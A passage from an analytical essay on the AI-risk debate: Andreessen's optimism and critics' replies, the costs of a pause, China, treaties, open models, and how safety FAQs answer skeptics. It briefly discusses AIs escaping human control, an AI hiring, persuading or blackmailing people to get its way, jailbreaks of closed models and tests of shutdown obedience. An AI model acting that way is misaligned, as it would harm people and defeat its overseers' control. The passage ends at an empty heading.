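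Andreessen worries most that China will dominate AI. He says its Communist Party sees the technology as a way to control people and means to spread it abroad through phone networks, loans and popular apps. Borrowing Ronald Reagan's Cold War strategy, "We win, they lose", he proposes letting large companies and startups build as fast as they can, with no government protection for either and no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. Governments would use AI for defense and help the West dominate the field, eventually even inside China. This argument seems to have worked well on politicians. *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (Mollman, 2023) reports his own account that discussions in Washington changed once he mentioned China.

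### Patel's reply

Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, responded with *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*. He agreed that regulation often backfires and that people overstate the danger of AI misinformation. These concessions separate him from the censors and bureaucrats whom Andreessen attacks for much of his essay. But Patel disputed the claim that people will completely control any system they build.

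His examples were accidents. The engineers who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want a meltdown, and the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not want to release a deadly virus. The Wuhan example is weak because nobody has established that the pandemic began there, and a reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site disputed it. But Chernobyl is enough to show that a machine may not do what the people who built and own it intended.

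Patel added that AI could become more powerful than any human. One reader objected that Andreessen had promised machines that help people think, not ones that surpass them. But Andreessen expects AI to help cure all diseases and make interstellar travel possible, and it is hard to believe that while arguing that AI is too weak to do great harm. Andreessen also predicts that AI will become the "control layer" for everything in the world, and concludes that how it is allowed to operate could matter more than anything ever has. He means this as a warning against censorship, but it is an equally good reason to find out whether the control layer works.

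Another reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site gave a better defense of Andreessen. The reader argued that law should rest on evidence, and that nuclear reactions and viruses demonstrably spread harm, whereas a superintelligence that escapes control exists only in people's imaginations. This repeats Andreessen's demand for a testable hypothesis, which is partly fair, since nobody can test how a superintelligence would behave before one exists. But people can test smaller claims that the warnings depend on, such as whether a model obeys an instruction to shut down or helps a beginner make a weapon. Such tests are an attempt to answer Andreessen's good question about how to recognize a danger zone. Andreessen does not apply the same standard to himself, because he predicts that technology will never destroy jobs on balance and that a world full of AI will be much safer without naming a result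 that would change his mind.

### Arguments about motives

The writer Alan Jacobs annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, and his notes are useful because he considers every scenario in which AI kills everyone implausible. He noticed that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when listing its benefits and as mere code when discussing its dangers. He also complained that Andreessen promised to judge the arguments on their merits and then called his opponents a cult. That complaint is a little harsh, since Andreessen does offer an argument, good or bad, that AI has no goals. But he spends more words on the people who worry about extinction than on their reasoning.

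Jacobs checked one of the links behind Andreessen's claim that universities and think tanks pay people to attack AI. It led to a Stanford project whose researchers, he says, had found many benefits as well as some causes for concern. He also pointed out that Andreessen grows richer when AI succeeds and never asks how this affects his own judgment. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture investor, also objected that Andreessen was psychoanalyzing people instead of answering them.

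Safety writers also question their opponents' motives. Bengio, for example, observes that arguments for acceleration often come from extremely rich people and from lobbies that want short-term profits. Suspicion of motives is more useful for judging a proposed rule than for judging the danger. If only the largest companies could afford to comply with a rule, Andreessen's bootleggers may have helped write it, and legislators should look for a cheaper way to provide the same protection. The danger could still be real, and Andreessen accepts that the Baptists are sometimes right.

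Andreessen also conflates people who worry about extinction with people who want speech codes. He treats "AI alignment" as a campaign, mostly by coastal elites, to decide what AI may say, and compares it to social media moderation. Jacobs thought it clear that the two groups are mostly different people. Alignment in the safety researchers' sense does not require censorship, and even a company that wanted a completely uncensored model would need alignment. Andreessen's case against the "thought police" may be sound, but it has no bearing on whether developers could lose control of an AI.

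Mowshowitz offered a kinder explanation in June 2023. He respected both Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen but found their arguments surprisingly poor, and he suggested that they might think society has only a single "Dial of Progress". Turning it up lets people build houses, power stations and software without having to ask permission for everything. Anyone who sees politics this way will expect even a narrow warning about AI to help turn the dial down everywhere, and will resist the warning without much regard for whether it is true.

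Mowshowitz partly agreed. He would push for as much progress as anyone is likely to allow, even though he thought AI might kill everyone, because a richer and more hopeful society would make better decisions about AI too. But he wanted an exception for the risk of extinction, and he proposed a trade. Safety writers would campaign harder for housing, energy and other kinds of progress, and in return optimists would shift their efforts to those subjects, discuss AI honestly, and perhaps support narrow safety measures in private. He also liked Hinton's suggestion that each dollar spent on making AI more capable be matched by roughly a dollar spent on making sure it doesn't kill us.

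His own comparison with Covid suggests that policy can do more than turn the dial up or down. Much of the public argument was about whether to have more restrictions or fewer, but people who cared about details still got different rules for indoor and outdoor activities. One reader went further and argued that people who believe in the dial help create it. During the pandemic, the reader said, officials simplified their advice about masks until it was wrong, because they assumed the public couldn't handle anything subtler. The theory is also a guess about what Andreessen privately thinks, though his essay gives it some support, since he writes that any framework for restricting speech will inevitably grow.

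Few working safety researchers seem to have answered Andreessen directly. One person who said they did technical AI safety work commented under Patel's reply that Andreessen was not worth engaging on any subject except investing. That comment gives readers who found Andreessen's essay convincing no reason to change their minds. Bengio's essay a year later does not mention Andreessen, but it addresses most of the same objections to slowing down.

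### What a delay would cost

Bengio accepts that delay has drawbacks but thinks it is justified. The strongest objection is that a short delay could become a long one. In a dialogue in the magazine Asterisk, one speaker contrasts two attitudes to progress. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI, tend to see progress as almost unstoppable, so that even a great effort would slow it only slightly. People who study the history of progress tend to see it as fragile, because most inventive periods were brief. If they are right, a one-year pause could turn into a ten-year one, and the drawbacks would grow accordingly.

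Another rejoinder is that a pause by careful developers lets careless ones catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful developers have an 80 percent chance of building superintelligence first. The chance of extinction is 4 percent if they do and 8 percent if careless developers get there first. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8, or 4.8 percent.

The careful developers now consider spending an extra year on safety, which would lower their own figure from 4 to 3 percent. Let *q* be the chance that they still come first after the delay. The overall risk, in percent, becomes

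3*q* + 8(1 − *q*) = 8 − 5*q*.

The table is based on the assumptions that the world has 8 billion people and that, as in the earlier calculation, 6 million lives are lost for each year that AI's medical benefits arrive late.

| Chance that careful developers still come first (*q*) | Risk of extinction | Expected deaths from extinction, compared with no delay | Net result after 6 million deaths from waiting |
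|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0% | 64 million fewer | 58 million lives saved |
| 70% | 4.5% | 24 million fewer | 18 million lives saved |
| 60% | 5.0% | 16 million more | 22 million lives lost |
| 50% | 5.5% | 56 million more | 62 million lives lost |

The delay saves lives if *q* stays above 65.5 percent. The threshold would be 64 percent if waiting caused no deaths, so the late cures barely change the result. But if AI would have prevented every death that year, waiting would lead to about 60 million deaths and the threshold would rise to 79 percent, which leaves the careful developers almost no room to lose ground. Except on the most hopeful view of AI medicine, the result depends mainly on how much of their lead the careful developers keep. The example also assumes that a year of safety work lowers their risk. If the risk stayed at 4 percent, no delay could save lives on balance.

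On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a response that December, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and its delay does not stop other companies.

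The estimate is awkward for both sides. If benefits arrive on roughly the same schedule as dangers, optimists can't say that Anthropic's pause delays cures by six weeks, and safety writers can't say that it gives the world six more weeks to prepare. The pause's value depends mainly on how well Anthropic uses the time to make its own model safer.

### Would China win?

Bengio shares some of Andreessen's fear. He thinks democracies protect human rights much better than autocracies do, and that autocrats already use AI for propaganda and surveillance. AGI could help them stay in power, and perhaps even lead to an autocratic world government. He calls the competition between the United States and China a "tragic dilemma". But he points out that the Chinese government fears American AI in much the same way, so each country gives the other a reason to hurry.

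He answers that an uncontrolled superintelligence would defeat both countries, whatever their politics. Neither would want the other to lose control of an AI, because a rogue AI would not stay within one country's borders. That gives them a reason to cooperate, at least on safety research that doesn't also make AI more capable. He adds that a rich country can afford both safety research and research that makes AI more capable.

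Patel argued that if China developed AI first, much of the harm would come from China ignoring alignment. If so, an American company that neglected alignment in order to win would cause much of the harm it was trying to prevent. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site thought Patel had this backwards, because a government that wants AI to enforce its political program has a strong reason to make AI obedient, perhaps stronger than that of companies hurrying to beat each other. The commenter has a point, but Andreessen's worry remains, since a perfectly aligned AI would be an excellent tool for a dictator to control people.

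Bengio's appeal to a common interest persuades only leaders who take loss of control seriously. A president who puts the chance of Chinese dominance at 40 percent and the chance of losing control of AI at 1 percent will probably choose to race. Bengio himself worries that leaders will give more weight to the threat from a rival, which centuries of war have made familiar, than to a danger they consider speculative. Andreessen's experience in Washington suggests that Bengio is right to worry.

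Andreessen's goal of beating China is hard to reconcile with his goal of removing every barrier to open-source AI, because Chinese developers can download whatever Americans publish. He could answer that he wants Western AI to dominate inside China as well, so each download counts as a small victory. That answer makes sense if the contest is about whose technology the world uses, but much less sense if it is about who has the better weapons.

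China's behavior in 2026 only partly fits Andreessen's prediction that it would push its AI into every country it could reach. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But the draft does not cover access through websites and apps, one of the routes Andreessen warned about, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

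The draft shows that Beijing will restrict its own AI companies when it sees a reason to. But a country can restrict exports simply to keep an advantage over its rivals. Bengio's hopes depend on whether China would accept limits on what it develops at home, and export controls provide little evidence about that.

### Treaties and the claim that it is too late

Andreessen thinks that stopping the spread of AI would take "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers". Bengio hopes for something narrower, a treaty. It would need a common interest, which he thinks the danger of extinction provides, and a way to check that everyone complies. He admits that AI makes checking hard because software is easy to change and hide. He draws lessons from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to share nuclear research with the Soviet Union. The two countries never agreed on it.

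He proposes getting around the problem by monitoring chips. Training the most advanced models takes large numbers of high-end chips, and very few companies can make them. Engineers might design these chips so that owners can't hide them and so that they run only code approved by an authority all parties accept. Inspectors would not then need to monitor anyone's laptop, which makes Andreessen's picture of black helicopters and confiscated processors much less persuasive.

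The treaty would work only as long as training powerful models requires the latest chips. If researchers found a way to train them with a small fraction of the computing, a treaty would have to cover far more ordinary machines, and enforcement would begin to look like what Andreessen fears. Bengio acknowledges the possibility but thinks it far from certain, and he recommends layering several safeguards so that safety does not depend on any one of them. A government could also evade the treaty by stealing a model from a company with poor security, because running or adapting a finished model is cheap and does not need the latest chips. He therefore wants AI companies to tighten their security quickly as AGI approaches. Poorer countries would have to join eventually, and he expects them to sign only if the treaty shares AI's benefits and forbids using AI to dominate them.

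Andreessen believes it is already too late for restrictions of any kind. He argues that plutonium is hard to get, but AI is math and code, which anyone can learn from free courses. Bengio partly agrees, because he thinks people may already have found most of the scientific principles behind AGI. But the plutonium comparison can also support regulation. The basic physics of nuclear weapons is in textbooks, and governments limit the spread of the bomb largely by controlling the material. They could control high-end chips in the same way, as long as the best AI models need them. Bengio notes that the cost of training such models is growing exponentially, so few organizations will be able to train them.

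Bengio also argues that regulation doesn't have to work perfectly to be worth having, because lowering the probability of a catastrophe would be a success. He suggests that governments without enough technical skill rely on private nonprofit organizations that compete to design better safety tests. An optimist can reply that rules mostly restrain people who were already fairly careful, and that regulated companies will try to shape the tests. Competition among testers might help with the second problem, but only if the companies cannot choose who tests them.

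Andreessen instead proposes enforcing existing laws, because he knows of no harmful use of AI that isn't already illegal. This works best for crimes such as bank fraud, where the police can look for a culprit. It does little about accidents, because a developer who loses control of a well-meant system may not have broken any law.

### Are open models safer?

An open model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can run and modify it. Andreessen values open models because students everywhere can learn from them and they prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. Others argue that if everyone had an AGI, the good AGIs would defeat the bad ones, since there are more good people than bad.

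In 2024 Bengio thought open models might well be doing more good than harm, because they let universities study safety and did not yet seem capable of causing a catastrophe. He expected the balance to change as AI improved, and he wanted elected governments rather than chief executives to decide when it had. He finds the subject painful and compares it to having the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. Few people would want that on the internet, even though sharing knowledge is usually good.

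He gives two reasons to doubt that good AIs would win. An owner's good intentions do not guarantee that the AI will behave well, and outnumbering the bad AIs does not help much where attack is easier than defense. Someone could prepare a biological weapon in secret and release it all at once, while defenders were still looking for a cure. He says countries have rarely used such weapons in war mainly because the disease might spread to their own people, a deterrent that would not apply to an AI trying to eliminate humanity.

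No one can take back an open model after its release. If somebody finds a way around its safeguards, the developer can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Users can also retrain the model to bring out dangerous abilities. A company that runs its model on its own computers can at least fix the faults it learns about.

Closed models have weaknesses too. As Bengio concedes, people trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Closed models also leave a great deal of power with the few companies that can afford to train them. An open release would spread some of that power, although it wouldn't let many more people train a leading model from scratch. The choice depends on whether one mainly fears tyranny, which is a good reason to prefer open models, or engineered pandemics, which are a good reason to keep the most capable ones closed.

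Evidence from November 2026 partly supports Bengio on misuse. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Some attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models. Others had bought illicitly resold access to models, which restricting open models would not prevent. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. So far, defense remains possible in computer security, as Andreessen hoped. Biology may be different, because people can't patch their bodies the way they patch software.

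### Did Andreessen answer his critics?

Andreessen answered at least one of these writers in person. On June 28, 2023, he appeared on the podcast of the writer Sam Harris, who had long worried about AI. In *Debating the Future of AI*, Harris (2023) lists alignment, regulation and war among the many topics they discussed. According to Summify's machine-made summary, also titled *Debating the Future of AI*, Andreessen again called existential risk a category error and a superstition, while Harris took it seriously.

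Andreessen followed the essay in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a shorter and more general defense of technology and markets. He took listeners' questions about it in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), but he seems never to have published a written reply to Patel or Mowshowitz. An encyclopedia article on the manifesto reports that he permanently blocked Patel on Twitter after Patel criticized it, although Patel's best-known criticism was of the June essay.

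Andreessen's position had changed little by 2026. In January his firm re-released *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a June 2023 conversation in which he defends the essay. In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would mostly extend human thinking rather than replace it, and that its long-term effects would be overwhelmingly good (*Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, Andreessen and Rogan, 2026). In June, in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), he blamed regulation, policy choices and a lack of infrastructure for many of the biggest obstacles to progress.

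In April 2026, in a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, Andreessen argued that change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because the world is messy and has 8 billion people. In 2023 he had expected AI to accelerate very quickly if governments allowed it. If change does come more slowly, a short delay would postpone fewer benefits than his essay implied, and legislators would have more time to write sensible rules. He would still need to explain to Patel why the people who build a very powerful AI can count on controlling it.

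## What do the question-and-answer collections do with objections?

Patel was answering one man and could quote his essay. People who write question-and-answer collections usually answer objections they have heard from many people, and they have to word those objections themselves. Bengio, for example, wrote both sides of the dialogue in his FAQ. A careless or unfriendly writer can make an objection sound weaker than it does when the people who hold it state it.

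### Five collections

The largest collection is AISafety.info, an interactive site started by Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety. It launched with 280 answers and hundreds more in draft, according to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also large, and readers reach it through a QR code at the end of each chapter. The campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI keep much shorter lists, PauseAI in *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* and ControlAI in a guide for supporters. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's (2023) survey of objections, *AI Risk Skepticism*, is the most academic of the five.

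| Collection | Who wrote it | Intended readers | Length | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISafety.info | Miles's project, with paid editors | Everyone, from beginners to future researchers | 280 answers at launch | Accepts the concern, then explains why extinction matters more |
| Supplement to the book | MIRI's communications team | Readers of the book | Questions for every chapter | Leads back to the book's main argument |
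| PauseAI's page | A campaign group | The public | Six objections | Two bullet points on each |
| ControlAI's guide | A campaign group | Its supporters | Three reactions | Tips and scripts for conversations |
| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey | Two safety researchers | AI researchers | Dozens of objections | Sorts objections by the error behind them |

Many of the questions on AISafety.info begin "Isn't the real concern...?", and the answers usually agree that the concern is real. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?* covers misuse, deepfakes, unemployment, surveillance and bias. On bias, the editors mention facial recognition systems that make more mistakes with Black faces and have led to wrongful arrests. They then quote Bengio, who asked whether people should ignore future rises in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts. Someone who worries about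 bias would recognize their own view in this answer. The editors are less convincing when they explain why the site still concentrates on extinction. They say superintelligence is imminent and matters most, but people who ask about bias often doubt that.

In the supplement, MIRI's *Are you just pessimistic?* imagines a reader who has heard hopeful stories from optimists and frightening ones from MIRI, and decides that the chance of catastrophe must lie in the middle. MIRI compares this to a prediction that in 200 years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. People could fill one book with stories in which the prediction comes true and another with stories in which it doesn't, but that wouldn't make the odds even. The prediction is too specific to come true unless someone powerful is trying to make it happen. MIRI thinks a future in which superintelligence is good for people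 is similarly specific.

This is a good answer to anyone who merely counts stories. But AI developers are trying to make the good future happen, so the comparison works only if MIRI is right that current methods give them very little control over what an AI will aim for. Many of the supplement's other answers depend on the same claim, which is probably why MIRI admits that they "all echo each other". A reader who rejects the claim therefore has a reason to reject many of the answers. MIRI adds that a reader who ends up at fifty-fifty has more than enough reason to support an aggressive international response.

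One of the six objections PauseAI answers is that regulation will prevent any harm. The group replies that regulation often lags behind technology and that competing companies can't be relied on to regulate themselves, so technical safety research is still crucial. This reply is odd for a group that wants governments to pause AI development. It probably reflects Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's survey, which the page summarizes and which mainly defends safety research.

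When someone says the danger sounds like science fiction, ControlAI advises supporters to acknowledge the concern, point to what AI can already do, and give examples of technologies that experts once dismissed. In 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb declared long-distance flying machines impossible, and the Wright brothers flew two years later. Such examples show that experts can be wrong about what is possible, but a skeptic could list just as many promised inventions that never arrived. Another of ControlAI's examples is the remark that the world needs only about five computers, which Thomas Watson of IBM probably never made.

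Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy consider the objection that nobody made rules for airplanes before working out how to fly them. They reply that safety researchers have already published much useful work, and that AI, unlike the airplane before 1903, is already in use. The second point is good because people can study the faults of today's systems while others build the next ones.

### Diagnosing skeptics or answering them

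In their survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy classify objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under section titles such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry". Classifying objections this way assumes that each one is mistaken before anyone has examined it. They do distinguish denialists, who dismiss the danger altogether, from skeptics, who accept some danger but doubt its extent. They promise to reveal the critics' motivations, but later write that they cannot in good faith comment on whether any skeptic has a hidden agenda.

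One of the people Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer is Rohin Shah, himself an AI safety researcher. Shah had estimated a 90 percent chance that things go well by default. The remaining 10 percent is twice the median in the survey Bengio cites, although the two questions differ. Shah argued that AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and that people would learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that this is "not necessarily true" and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst, but Shah could accept both statements without changing his estimate.

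Another of their replies changes the subject. Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society, objected that every doomsday scenario needs a long chain of events and fails if any link fails. The survey calls this incorrect because AI already does harm and would be disastrous in the wrong hands. But Shermer was talking about the end of the world, and present harm doesn't make a long chain any more likely to hold. A better reply would estimate the probability of each link and show whether the combined probability is low enough to ignore.

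Two years earlier, Yampolskiy (2021), in a paper also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, tried to explain why some people doubt the danger. He calls skeptics "very smart, ethical human beings" but compares AI risk denial to climate change denial. He says some skeptics lack expertise, some are experts in the wrong field, some have not read the literature, and many in the industry have a conflict of interest. Each explanation fits somebody, but together they can disqualify almost anyone. They would rule out a psychologist for lacking expertise, and an AI researcher for having the wrong expertise or a career to protect.

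Even readers on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, found this unfair. In the discussion *Roman Yampolskiy posted a preprint for "AI Risk Skepticism"*, one reader complained that the paper uses scientific consensus against the deniers but calls researchers' consensus mistaken when it favors the deniers.

Yampolskiy cites Maciej Cegłowski when he gives web developers as an example of people whose opinions on AI safety get too much attention. MIRI had treated Cegłowski very differently. Cegłowski gave his talk in Zagreb in October 2016. The text on his website, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), begins with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk nearly ten years later.

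MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* restates 22 of his criticisms and answers each one. Half are "inside-view" arguments about whether the case for worry is correct, and half are "outside-view" arguments about the kind of people who believe it and what the belief does to them. One inside-view argument is that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not have made a cat get into a carrier, so a superhuman AI without a body might be just as bad at controlling people. MIRI replies that an AI with an internet connection could hire someone to move the cat. It adds that people are much easier than cats to persuade, hire or blackmail through words alone.

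MIRI also concedes a good deal. Cegłowski doubted that people who can't build a secure webcam could program perfect ethics into a self-improving machine on the first attempt. MIRI agrees, and takes this as a reason to give advanced AI limited tasks and to design it so that mistakes are survivable. Cegłowski also suggested that an advanced AI might be as unambitious as a brilliant roommate of his who did little but play World of Warcraft. MIRI accepts that limited ambitions are possible but expects companies to earn more from systems that do as much as they can.

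The survey quotes an objection from this exchange, that current AI systems are "relatively simple mathematical objects" and that feeding them more data will not make them improve themselves. The wording is MIRI's paraphrase of Cegłowski, so readers may mistake his opponents' summary for his own words.

MIRI's summaries are not always faithful either. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it is fun to think about but can't be tested by experiment. MIRI restates this complaint about evidence as one about psychology, warning that believers will drift away from reality into abstract thought. MIRI's answer is better than its summary, because MIRI admits there that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI is "a huge problem".

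MIRI distrusts outside-view arguments in general because it thinks a good argument should be more persuasive when its conclusion is true than when it is false. Mockery fails this test, since a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to mock as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. MIRI concludes that once people have heard the arguments for a strange idea, they should stop giving much weight to how strange it looked. This is reasonable advice for readers who can judge the arguments, but those who can't may sensibly keep in mind that most people who predicted the end of the world were wrong.

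At the end, MIRI lists five propositions and says that giving up any of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. They include the claims that an agent can grow more powerful without growing kinder, that companies have strong incentives to build autonomous agents that maximize their goals, and that AI could improve itself with doubling times closer to weeks than to years. A skeptic can look for evidence against these propositions. MIRI's method also comes much closer to stating opponents' views in a form they would accept. Few skeptics would agree that their view is an illusion, but Cegłowski could probably have accepted most of the 22 summaries.

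### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Swoboda and colleagues went further and restated three popular arguments as numbered premises, so that a reader can see exactly which premise to reject. One is the "checkpoints" argument, that people will have several chances to intervene before a superintelligence can threaten them.

Another objection is that AI could cause extinction only through human frailty, such as greed, carelessness and ignorance. On this view, society already has good reasons to work on those failings, so it need not spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several research teams might each act sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination. Calling that frailty too would stretch the word to cover every possible accident and make the advice to reduce frailty too vague to follow. Working out which failings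 matter most may also require studying takeover scenarios.

They state the distraction argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public discussion toward future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their legislation on possible future AI.
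2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

**Conclusion:** Talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the dispute is about whether the premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

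Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think that ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about AI, and that investment could also pay for work on present harms. They dismiss the link between worry and investment too quickly, because the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic cited the dangers of AI as a reason for starting their companies, which have since attracted enormous sums.

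The collections accept that executives are prominent in AI policy but point out that executives have long dominated policy in other industries, including tobacco and energy, and usually played down the risks. Also, many people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had no financial stake in AI companies.

As evidence that companies pay attention to present problems, they cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model unacceptable. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators. They think this suggests that OpenAI wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. But a company could silence its staff about present problems and still talk about distant ones in public.

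On politicians, they add President Biden's executive order on AI to the example of Newsom's bills and veto. The order covered bias, fraud and job losses.

They also doubt the second premise, because attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. AI ethics organizations kept their funding, and Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. They concede that there may still be some distraction. For example, a developer worried about bias might want to clean up the data a model learns from, while one worried about extinction might consider that useless.

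These examples show that politicians and companies did not forget present harms. They can't show whether the same people would have done more about those harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, as the critics claim. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024. Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute and so has an interest in the result, although readers can check the premises for themselves.

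The critics might also object to the reconstruction. Swoboda and colleagues say they care less about "exegetic accuracy" than about a clear argument, and they don't attribute the premises to anyone in particular. A critic could drop all four effects and argue instead that legislators have limited time and newspapers have limited space. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on present harms, takes a similar position in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It says it takes long-term risks seriously too, but objects that AGI and superintelligence get too much attention when highly capable models already need urgent regulation.

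Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this more directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments run in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

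Headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely whatever they had read. The main exception was in the second experiment, where people rated present harms 0.42 points less serious on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment.

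In 2017 MIRI predicted that attention to one kind of AI danger would probably draw attention to related kinds. The first experiment gave this some support, since the headlines about existential threats also slightly raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause present harms. The effect was weaker in the third experiment, so the safest conclusion is that the headlines had little influence on concern about present harms in either direction. These results are good evidence about what people think just after reading the news, but they provide little evidence about how legislators spend their time or which projects foundations fund, where distraction could do more damage.

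Some safety campaigners needlessly make the charge more plausible. In ControlAI's script for answering people who mention more immediate problems, the supporter is supposed to say that if people lose control of AI, "none of our other problems matter". The script ends a few lines later with the assurance that nobody has to choose between addressing today's problems and making AI safe.

Some people who don't want more regulation also make the distraction argument. Among the podcast guests that Koçak and colleagues studied, it appears alongside the complaint that fear of AI hinders progress and gives people a pretext to control regulation.

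Proving that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms wouldn't settle whether they should stop talking about it. The talk may be worth some lost attention to those harms if the danger is serious, and it is a waste of time if the danger is imaginary, even if it distracts from nothing. The argument is therefore unlikely to persuade anyone who disagrees with the critic about how large the danger is.

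### Which objections get answers?

AISafety.info is large enough that it probably mentions almost every objection, so gaps are easier to see in the shorter lists. The table shows the objections that at least three of the five collections answer. In the table, the survey counts as answering all six objections on PauseAI's page, because that page summarizes the survey.

| Objection | Collections that answer it |
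|---|---|
| AI is only a tool, or people will stay in control of it | AISafety.info, the book's supplement, PauseAI, the survey |
| Dangerous AI is far off or belongs in science fiction | PauseAI, ControlAI, the survey |
| Other problems matter more | AISafety.info, ControlAI, the survey |
| A very intelligent AI would turn out to be kind | The book's supplement, PauseAI, the survey |

PauseAI and the survey answer the objection that machines can never match human abilities, while MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 1* refers readers to the book.

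The downsides of slowing down get much less attention, although they are central to Andreessen's case. PauseAI's page doesn't mention them. ControlAI includes the reaction "This is anti-progress" but only briefly advises readers to say that they support AI development, stress that safety enables innovation, and compare AI with other industries that have safety measures. None of this advice would help a supporter answer someone who asks how many patients will die while a cure is delayed.

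Neither campaign group's list covers open models or the fear that safety rules will concentrate power in a few companies. Yampolskiy's 2021 paper lists 35 kinds of objection but doesn't cover these topics either. It also omits two arguments that appear in the *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*: that financial markets would look different if investors expected superintelligence soon, and that people would already have seen alien AIs if civilizations could build superintelligence before dying out. The alien argument is weak, because if intelligent life is very rare, there would be no alien AIs to see. The market argument deserves a proper answer, since investors lose money when they are wrong.

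The most serious omission from the short lists is Andreessen's argument about China. Neither PauseAI's page nor ControlAI's guide gives supporters a reply to it.

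## Is dangerous AI too far off, or too slow, to worry about?

Three of the five collections answer the objection that dangerous AI is far off. Events can test this objection better than most. Its older form holds that machines lack real intelligence, so AGI must be many decades or even centuries away. Bengio often heard that AIs just predict the next word, will never be conscious, or cannot have "true" intelligence.

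He answers that such statements confuse how a system works with what it can do. A system that works nothing like a brain could still design a virus, and lacking consciousness would not make it less dangerous. Predicting the next word can also be hard. To reliably predict the word after "so the answer is" on new problems, a program has to be able to solve them.

This reply removes a reason to think dangerous AI impossible, but it doesn't show that anyone will build it soon. In the June 2023 FAQ, Bengio gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, or between 2028 and 2043. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, his range had been 20 to 100 years. The two ranges overlap only at 20 years, so a leading expert had come to think nearly all of his earlier range unlikely. Even if an optimist concludes that nobody should trust such forecasts, that doesn't justify waiting, because someone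 who can't tell when superhuman AI will arrive can't say that it is far away.

One of the FAQ's imagined doubters compares research to climbing a mountain and finding another one behind it. Bengio agrees that this often happens, but says his concern doesn't depend on larger models and better engineering being enough, because researchers with billions of dollars in funding are also working on whatever else is needed.

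He also argues that governments need a long time to prepare, because laws, regulators and treaties take years, sometimes decades, to set up. If a treaty takes 10 years and superhuman AI is 15 years away, governments have to start work on the treaty within 5 years.

### What has happened since 2024

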